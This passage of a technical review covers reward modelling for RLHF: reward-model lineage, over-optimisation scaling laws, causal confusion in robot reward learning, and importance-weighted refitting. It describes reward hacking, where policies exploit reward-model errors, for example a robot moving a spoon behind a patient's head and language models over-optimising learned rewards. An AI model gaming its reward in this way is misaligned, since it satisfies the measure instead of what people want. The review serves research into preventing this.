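Variety is useful only if the responses stay good. Li and Khashabi tried two ways to make Llama 3.1's own responses more varied. Sampling more randomly gave win rates of 26 to 27 per cent, and asking for something different each time gave 21.4 per cent, compared with 29.4 per cent for the mixture. The scoring model also rated these responses far below those in the mixture.

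They improved results further by keeping only the best 40 per cent of the outside pairs before mixing them with on-policy ones. When they tested selection methods on outside pairs alone, choosing the pairs with the highest total reward usually worked better than choosing those with the largest reward gap. This seems to conflict with Melikidze and colleagues' finding that weak responses are valuable. The difference may be due to how strong the student was before this training. Llama 3.1 started with a win rate of 24 per cent, while Melikidze and colleagues' student started with 8 per cent. Many UltraFeedback pairs may contain two responses worse than anything Llama 3.1 would normally write, so it probably had less to learn from them.

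### A reward model from a different family than the policy

A policy can do much worse with a reward model from a different family. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to build the reward model on a model of the same lineage as the policy, even if another scores higher on a benchmark.

In the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, the 8B version built on Llama 3.1 scores 84.1 per cent on RewardBench 2, and the one built on Qwen 3 scores 78.4. A developer training a Qwen policy who followed the advice would choose the Qwen version despite its lower score. The benchmark scores don't show which version is better for that developer, because the test responses come from many models and the developer needs accuracy on responses from one policy.

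One possible reason for the effect is that a reward model gives higher scores to text that resembles its base model's writing. Training depends only on differences between the policy's responses, so it wouldn't be affected if every response got the same bonus. The bonus may be nearly constant when the policy and the reward model are related. When they aren't, some responses will resemble the base model's style more than others, and training may push the policy towards that style instead of towards better answers. Another possible reason is that a related base model represents the policy's typical mistakes better.

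Lineage could have affected the medical experiment of Zhang and colleagues, in which the reward models were based on Llama and the policy on Qwen. All three reward models had this mismatch, so it doesn't directly explain why the off-policy one did worst. But a Qwen-based reward model, which the experiment didn't include, might have made better use of Gemini's responses.

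## What happens when the trained policy leaves the data

Responses collected from a policy before training match the ones its reward model has to score at first, but each update changes the policy's responses a little. After thousands of updates, the policy may mostly produce behaviour that was rare or absent in the comparisons. Training favours any unfamiliar behaviour that the reward model overrates, and held-out pairs from the original data hardly test for such errors.

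Early evidence came from reward models that researchers stopped updating. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues tried collecting all their comparisons at the start of training instead of throughout. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so rallies repeated endlessly. In *Reward Learning from Human Preferences and Demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) added demonstrations of good play to the comparisons. Reward hacking, in which an agent collects reward without doing what people want, persisted only when they froze the preference feedback. They took this as a sign that people can prevent reward hacking in Atari games by continuing to judge new clips.

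### The curve of over-optimisation

Collecting enough human labels to measure the decline precisely is far too expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they kept a tenth of these for testing. They fitted smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to the other labels and optimised against each one with best-of-n sampling or PPO. The gold score first rose and then fell, while the learned reward kept rising.

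Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the initial one. Two formulas fit the gold score R well:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d).

The coefficient α sets the early gain, and β sets how quickly the reward model's errors cancel it. For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, which gives the number of samples needed to reach a given d. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, which takes about 1,400 samples, and returns to zero when d is 5. Halving β doubles the peak score and moves the peak to d = 5, which would take about 200 billion samples. A better reward model can therefore move the decline beyond any practical number of samples.

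Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Its coefficients changed smoothly with the size of the reward model. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Reinforcement learning needed much more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling to reach its peak, so the same KL divergence from the initial policy can mean very different amounts of optimisation.

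Independent, normally distributed errors in the reward model can't explain why the true reward falls, because with such errors it would keep rising with the learned reward, as it does in the best-of-n analysis by Gui and colleagues. Gao and colleagues conclude that the errors must have some other distribution or that another mechanism is at work. Errors that grow as the policy leaves the data would be one mechanism.

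Methods that don't train a separate reward model, such as DPO, have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits these methods when win rates judged by GPT-4 replace the gold score. The formula's error was half that of a quadratic curve.

### How much more data helps

Gao and colleagues also found that with more comparisons, the policy reached higher gold scores and over-optimised less. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times instead of once did not change the gold score, but using four times as many comparisons raised it substantially. This makes it a little less likely that the reward model fitted to the trimmed NetHack data failed for lack of training steps, although the tasks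 are very different.

*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes a simple formula for the effect of dataset size, which an earlier study had not found. In this formula, the gain in true reward grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the maximum KL divergence allowed between the trained policy and the reference policy.

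The derivation treats the true rewards of all possible responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A response that appears in no comparison therefore has an expected reward equal to the mean, so a policy can do no better in expectation than to pick the best response that judges compared. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, so the expected gain for a single prompt is at most σ√(2 ln(1 + 2M)). A separate argument also limits it to σ√(2K).

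With 3,000 comparisons, the first limit is 4.2σ, and a KL divergence above 8.7 can't raise it. With 300,000 comparisons, the limit is 5.2σ, so collecting a hundred times as much data raises the possible gain by only 24 per cent. Engineers should let the KL budget grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model to label up to 300,000 pairs for 1,000 prompts, and trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The formula explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation and fitted much better than linear or square-root growth in M.

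In this model, the best response in the data is a strict upper limit, and more comparisons help because the best response in a larger sample is better. But the independence assumption itself rules out extrapolation. A network that learns features shared by many responses could exceed that limit and might still improve just as slowly with more data, so the model's good fit doesn't show whether the limit exists in practice.

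### Accurate reward models that trained poor policies

Robot simulations show more clearly what goes wrong outside the data. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained an expert policy on the true reward, then recorded it acting at random 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 per cent of the time, much as D-REX added noise to a cloned policy. The recordings ranged from expert behaviour to random movement, so they had both a wide spread of returns and excellent examples.

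The researchers compared every pair among 40, 120 or 324 trajectories, which gave 780, 7,140 or 52,326 comparisons. They used the true reward to label each comparison without errors. They fitted a small network to the comparisons, tested it on 1,770 pairs from 60 other trajectories, and used it as the reward to train new policies for a million steps. In the three main tasks, a robot arm had to reach a target, feed a patient with a spoon, or scratch an itch on a patient's arm.

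| Task | Comparisons | Pairwise accuracy (%) | Success, learned reward (%) | Success, true reward (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 780 | 93.9 | 4.0 | 82.7 |
| Reaching | 52,326 | 96.6 | 10.0 | 82.7 |
| Feeding | 780 | 89.1 | 5.7 | 99.0 |
| Feeding | 52,326 | 97.6 | 60.3 | 99.0 |
| Scratching | 780 | 86.9 | 0.0 | 97.0 |
| Scratching | 52,326 | 92.8 | 1.3 | 97.0 |

Each poor policy scored higher than the expert on the learned reward it was trained on, so weak training of the policies doesn't explain the failures. With the largest dataset for reaching, for example, the failed policy got a learned reward of 45.0 and the expert got 3.4.

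The feeding task has the simplest explanation. In most recordings, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. Let x be the spoon's position in centimetres along that line, with the mouth at 0 and negative values in front of it. The true reward for position falls with distance from the mouth in either direction, like −|x|, but the network learned something closer to x. The two are equal when x is negative, but 10 centimetres behind the mouth, −|x| is −10 and x is +10. The robot therefore moved the spoon towards the back of the patient's head and even behind it.

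In the reaching task, states with a high reward happened to have slightly higher joint speeds, so the network learned a small positive weight for speed. This weight had little effect within the recorded range of speeds, but the new policy made the robot fold its arm and spin so fast that the weight produced a huge reward. In the scratching task, the robot turned the last part of its arm in circles because the network had put too much weight on two of the joints.

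Tien and colleagues call this causal confusion, meaning that the network rewards features that accompany good behaviour instead of those that make it good. When they removed inputs that don't affect the true reward, such as joint speed, the reaching policy improved drastically. This didn't help with feeding, because the spoon's position does matter there and the network had learned the wrong relationship between that position and the reward. Removing irrelevant inputs wasn't enough for scratching either. That policy improved sharply only when the researchers added an input indicating whether a scratch had occurred.

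With noisy labels, reward models with 99.5 per cent validation accuracy produced worse policies than models that were trained on less data and had 98.5 per cent accuracy. In another comparison, a larger network was closer to the true reward than a smaller one on the recorded states, but further from it on the states that the trained policies visited.

### Whether more varied data cured the confusion

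More comparisons greatly improved feeding but barely improved reaching and scratching. HalfCheetah was an exception. With 780 comparisons, the learned reward gave a higher score to the poor policy trained on it than to the expert, but with 7,140 or more, it scored the expert about as high or higher. Tien and colleagues attribute this to the task's simplicity, since the true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, which is one of the network's inputs. This explanation also fits the success of T-REX and D-REX on running robots.

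The larger datasets contained more recordings from the same six noise levels, so they didn't necessarily contain new kinds of behaviour. For example, more random arm movements will rarely bring a spoon behind a patient's head. Recordings saved at different stages of an agent's training, as in T-REX, did no better than noisy ones on the reaching task. These experiments are evidence against the value of a wider range of returns. They didn't test whether it helps to vary the features that the network confuses, because none of them added comparisons aimed at that confusion, such as a spoon at the mouth against a spoon behind the head.

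The researchers also tried adding new labels during training. In each round, they recorded ten trajectories from the latest policy, compared them with each other and with the old trajectories, and continued training both the reward model and the policy. After 50 rounds, the reward model's accuracy was still high, but the policy still performed poorly. They describe this experiment as preliminary, but its result conflicts with the Atari result of Ibarz and colleagues. One possible reason is that each round adjusted a reward model that had already learned the wrong reward, instead of fitting a new one. New labels may also not be enough if the network cannot easily learn a function such as "has scratched" from low-level measurements.

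### Language models tested on unfamiliar preferences

Tests on language models usually measure the effect of changing the dataset rather than the effect of a policy's drift during training. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested dataset changes in weak-to-strong training, where a small model labels comparisons and a larger one learns from the labels. The small reward models had 1 or 1.7 billion parameters and the large ones had 8 billion. They trained each pair on one of three helpfulness datasets or one of three harmlessness datasets, then tested it on all three datasets in that category.

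With the simplest training method, the large model beat its small teacher in 22 of 24 tests on unfamiliar datasets. Its average advantage was about 2.4 percentage points on these datasets, compared with 1.2 on familiar ones, but the advantage varied a lot. A Llama model trained on UltraFeedback beat its teacher by 5.8 points on one unfamiliar dataset and by only 0.6 on another.

On familiar data, the weakly supervised model was on average 1.0 point less accurate than a large model trained on correct labels from the same dataset. On unfamiliar data, it was 6.4 points less accurate than a large model trained on correct labels from the dataset being tested. Only about 1.2 of those points came from the teacher's labels. The other 5.2 came from training on comparisons from a different dataset, and would remain even if every training label were correct.

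Le and colleagues then added a penalty that keeps the large model's internal representations close to those it had before this training. The penalty cut the loss due to weak labels on unfamiliar data from 1.2 points to 0.2. By construction, it couldn't change the 5.2 points that a model trained on correct labels also loses. The datasets differ in prompts, writing styles and labelling rules, so the experiment can't show which of these caused the loss. Apart from a small test that picked the best of four responses, the experiment measured only accuracy, so it doesn't show how much worse a policy would perform in reinforcement learning.

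### Reweighting old comparisons

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) argue in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a fixed reward model may stay wrong even with unlimited data if it is misspecified, meaning that no choice of parameters lets it represent the true reward exactly. Training fits such a model best where the data are common. When the policy changes, different parameters would fit better, but training on more data from the old policy won't produce them.

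In a hypothetical case, the true reward of an explanation is k − k²/4, where k is the number of examples in it. Two examples are best, and four are as bad as none. The reward model can fit only a straight line. In its training data, 99 per cent of the comparisons are between explanations with zero examples and one, and 1 per cent are between explanations with three and four. With unlimited comparisons that follow the Bradley–Terry model, the best line adds 0.73 for each example. A policy trained on this line keeps adding examples. Once 99 per cent of the policy's pairs compare three examples with four, and the rest compare zero with one, the best line for its pairs subtracts 0.73 for each example. Collecting more comparisons in the original proportions would leave the slope at +0.73.

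Importance weighting corrects the proportions without new labels. Each old comparison gets a weight equal to the probability of its two responses under the current policy, divided by their probability under the policy that produced them:

w = [π_now(A) × π_now(B)] / [π_old(A) × π_old(B)].

Multiplying each pair's loss by its weight w gives, on average, the loss on the current policy's pairs. In the example, comparisons of three against four get a weight of 99, the others get about 0.01, and the refitted line slopes downwards.

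The method fails if the data contain no comparisons of three against four, because there is nothing to give a weight of 99. A language model gives every possible response some probability, so in principle the formula is always defined. But if the current policy favours a response that the old one gave once in a billion attempts, a dataset of half a million responses almost certainly won't include it. If a few rare pairs do appear, they may get enormous weights, and the refitted model then depends on a handful of labels. Ackermann and colleagues prove a limit on the error that is proportional to the largest weight.

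They fit a reward model, train the policy on 100,000 samples, weight the original comparisons to match the new policy, refit the reward model, and repeat. Each time, they also make the latest policy the reference for the KL penalty. They used an existing 8-billion-parameter reward model to provide the labels and evaluate the results. The table gives win rates against the datasets' reference responses after up to 300,000 samples.

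| Language model | Task | Before reinforcement learning (%) | Ordinary reinforcement learning (%) | Three rounds with refitting (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | Summaries | 17.8 | 62.9 | 73.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Summaries | 31.6 | 80.5 | 89.6 |
| Pythia 2.8B | Summaries | 28.1 | 47.3 | 75.4 |
| Pythia 6.9B | Summaries | 27.5 | 64.9 | 79.8 |
| Pythia 1B | Chat | 12.5 | 21.3 | 24.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Chat | 39.3 | 66.1 | 69.5 |

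The gains are large for summaries and modest for chat. The win rate on summaries also rose when GPT-4.1 nano was both labeller and judge, from 57.0 to 70.4 per cent.

It is less clear that the weights caused these gains. In a test with one run per variant, the win rate was 59.6 per cent with ordinary training, 67.5 per cent when only the KL reference was moved, and 71.7 per cent with the full method. Moving the reference accounts for about two thirds of the improvement. The remaining gain is 4.2 points, and results in the main experiment varied by 2 or 3 points from run to run.

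The weights in the language-model experiments were also nearly equal. To keep them stable, Ackermann and colleagues put a blend of both policies in the denominator, which caps each weight at 10, and then raised the result to the power 0.001. A weight of 10 becomes 1.002. If all 100 tokens in a pair have become half as probable, the pair still gets a weight of 0.93. Refitting may have helped simply because a newly trained reward model makes different mistakes from the one the policy has learned to exploit, much as the members of an ensemble make different mistakes from one another. The ablations don't include an unweighted refit, which would test this.

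A smaller experiment supports the principle better. It used a two-dimensional action, a tiny network as the reward model, and the full weights. Ordinary training stagnated, while three rounds of refitting got close to the best policy.

### Giving the reward model the policy's internal states

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* describes another way to update a reward model without new labels. The policy's last layer produces a list of numbers for each token of a response, and the reward model learns to combine these numbers with the text. After each policy update, the method takes the highest- and lowest-scoring of several responses to a prompt, treats them as a labelled pair, and adjusts only the part of the reward model that combines these inputs and computes the score. A second term in the loss pushes the responses' scores apart.

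For Llama 3 8B, the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 28.4 per cent with a frozen reward model to 34.5 per cent with one trained to use the internal states. Updating only the scoring layer, without the internal states, gave 31.0 per cent. Adding the states without training the reward model to use them gave 24.4 per cent, and replacing them with random noise gave 25.4 per cent. The internal states therefore seem to contain useful information, but only for a reward model trained to use them.

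The reward model's accuracy on UltraFeedback test pairs also rose, from 72.3 to 78.6 per cent. This is surprising, since the program made the training pairs from the reward model's own scores. But the test pairs come from the original dataset, so they don't show whether the model became more accurate on the responses that the policy had drifted towards. The method has no outside check on those responses. If apologies lead the reward model to score one response higher with high confidence, that response becomes the winner in the next training pair.

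### What each remedy can repair

| Remedy | New information | What it can repair | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | None | A compromise that suited the old policy | Errors about behaviour missing from the comparisons |
| Policy's internal states | Another description of each response | Distinctions that the reward model missed in the text | Errors that the reward model makes confidently |
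| Penalty for leaving the reference policy | None | Nothing in the reward model, but it limits how far the policy can exploit errors | Errors close to the reference policy |
| Fresh labels | Judgements of current behaviour | Errors about behaviour that the policy has produced | Features that the reward model can't observe or learn |

A KL penalty keeps the policy where the reward model is still fairly accurate, so it also holds back improvements further away. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty had about the same effect on the gold score as stopping training earlier. For a given KL divergence, it raised the learned reward but not the gold score, though they warn that this may depend on their settings. Ackermann and colleagues got better results by moving the reference policy, which suggests that a fixed reference can be too restrictive. Weakening the penalty also improved ordinary training,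 but not enough to match their full method.

The penalty must also be hard to exploit. Tien and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish recorded behaviour from the policy's, used it to estimate the divergence between them, and subtracted that estimate from the reward. They didn't update the classifier while training the policy, and the policy learned to exploit it too, so performance got worse. For language models, engineers can compute the divergence from the trained and original models' probabilities, so they don't need a classifier that the policy could exploit.

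Of these remedies, only fresh labels can teach the reward model that a new kind of behaviour is bad. Bai and colleagues collected them weekly to cover the higher scores their policy reached, but they can also correct a policy that has gone wrong. They cost more than the other three remedies, and they don't help if the reward model lacks the necessary inputs. When Tien and colleagues hid the food from the reward model in the feeding task, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and succeeded 4 per cent of the time. More labels for spilled food would have helped little, because the reward model couldn't detect the food.

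Also, judges can label the policy's own behaviour only after it occurs. A judge can't penalise the robot for putting a spoon behind the patient's head until the robot has done it. Waiting for the failure is acceptable in a simulator but not with a real patient, so engineers would have to think of it beforehand and add it to the comparisons themselves.
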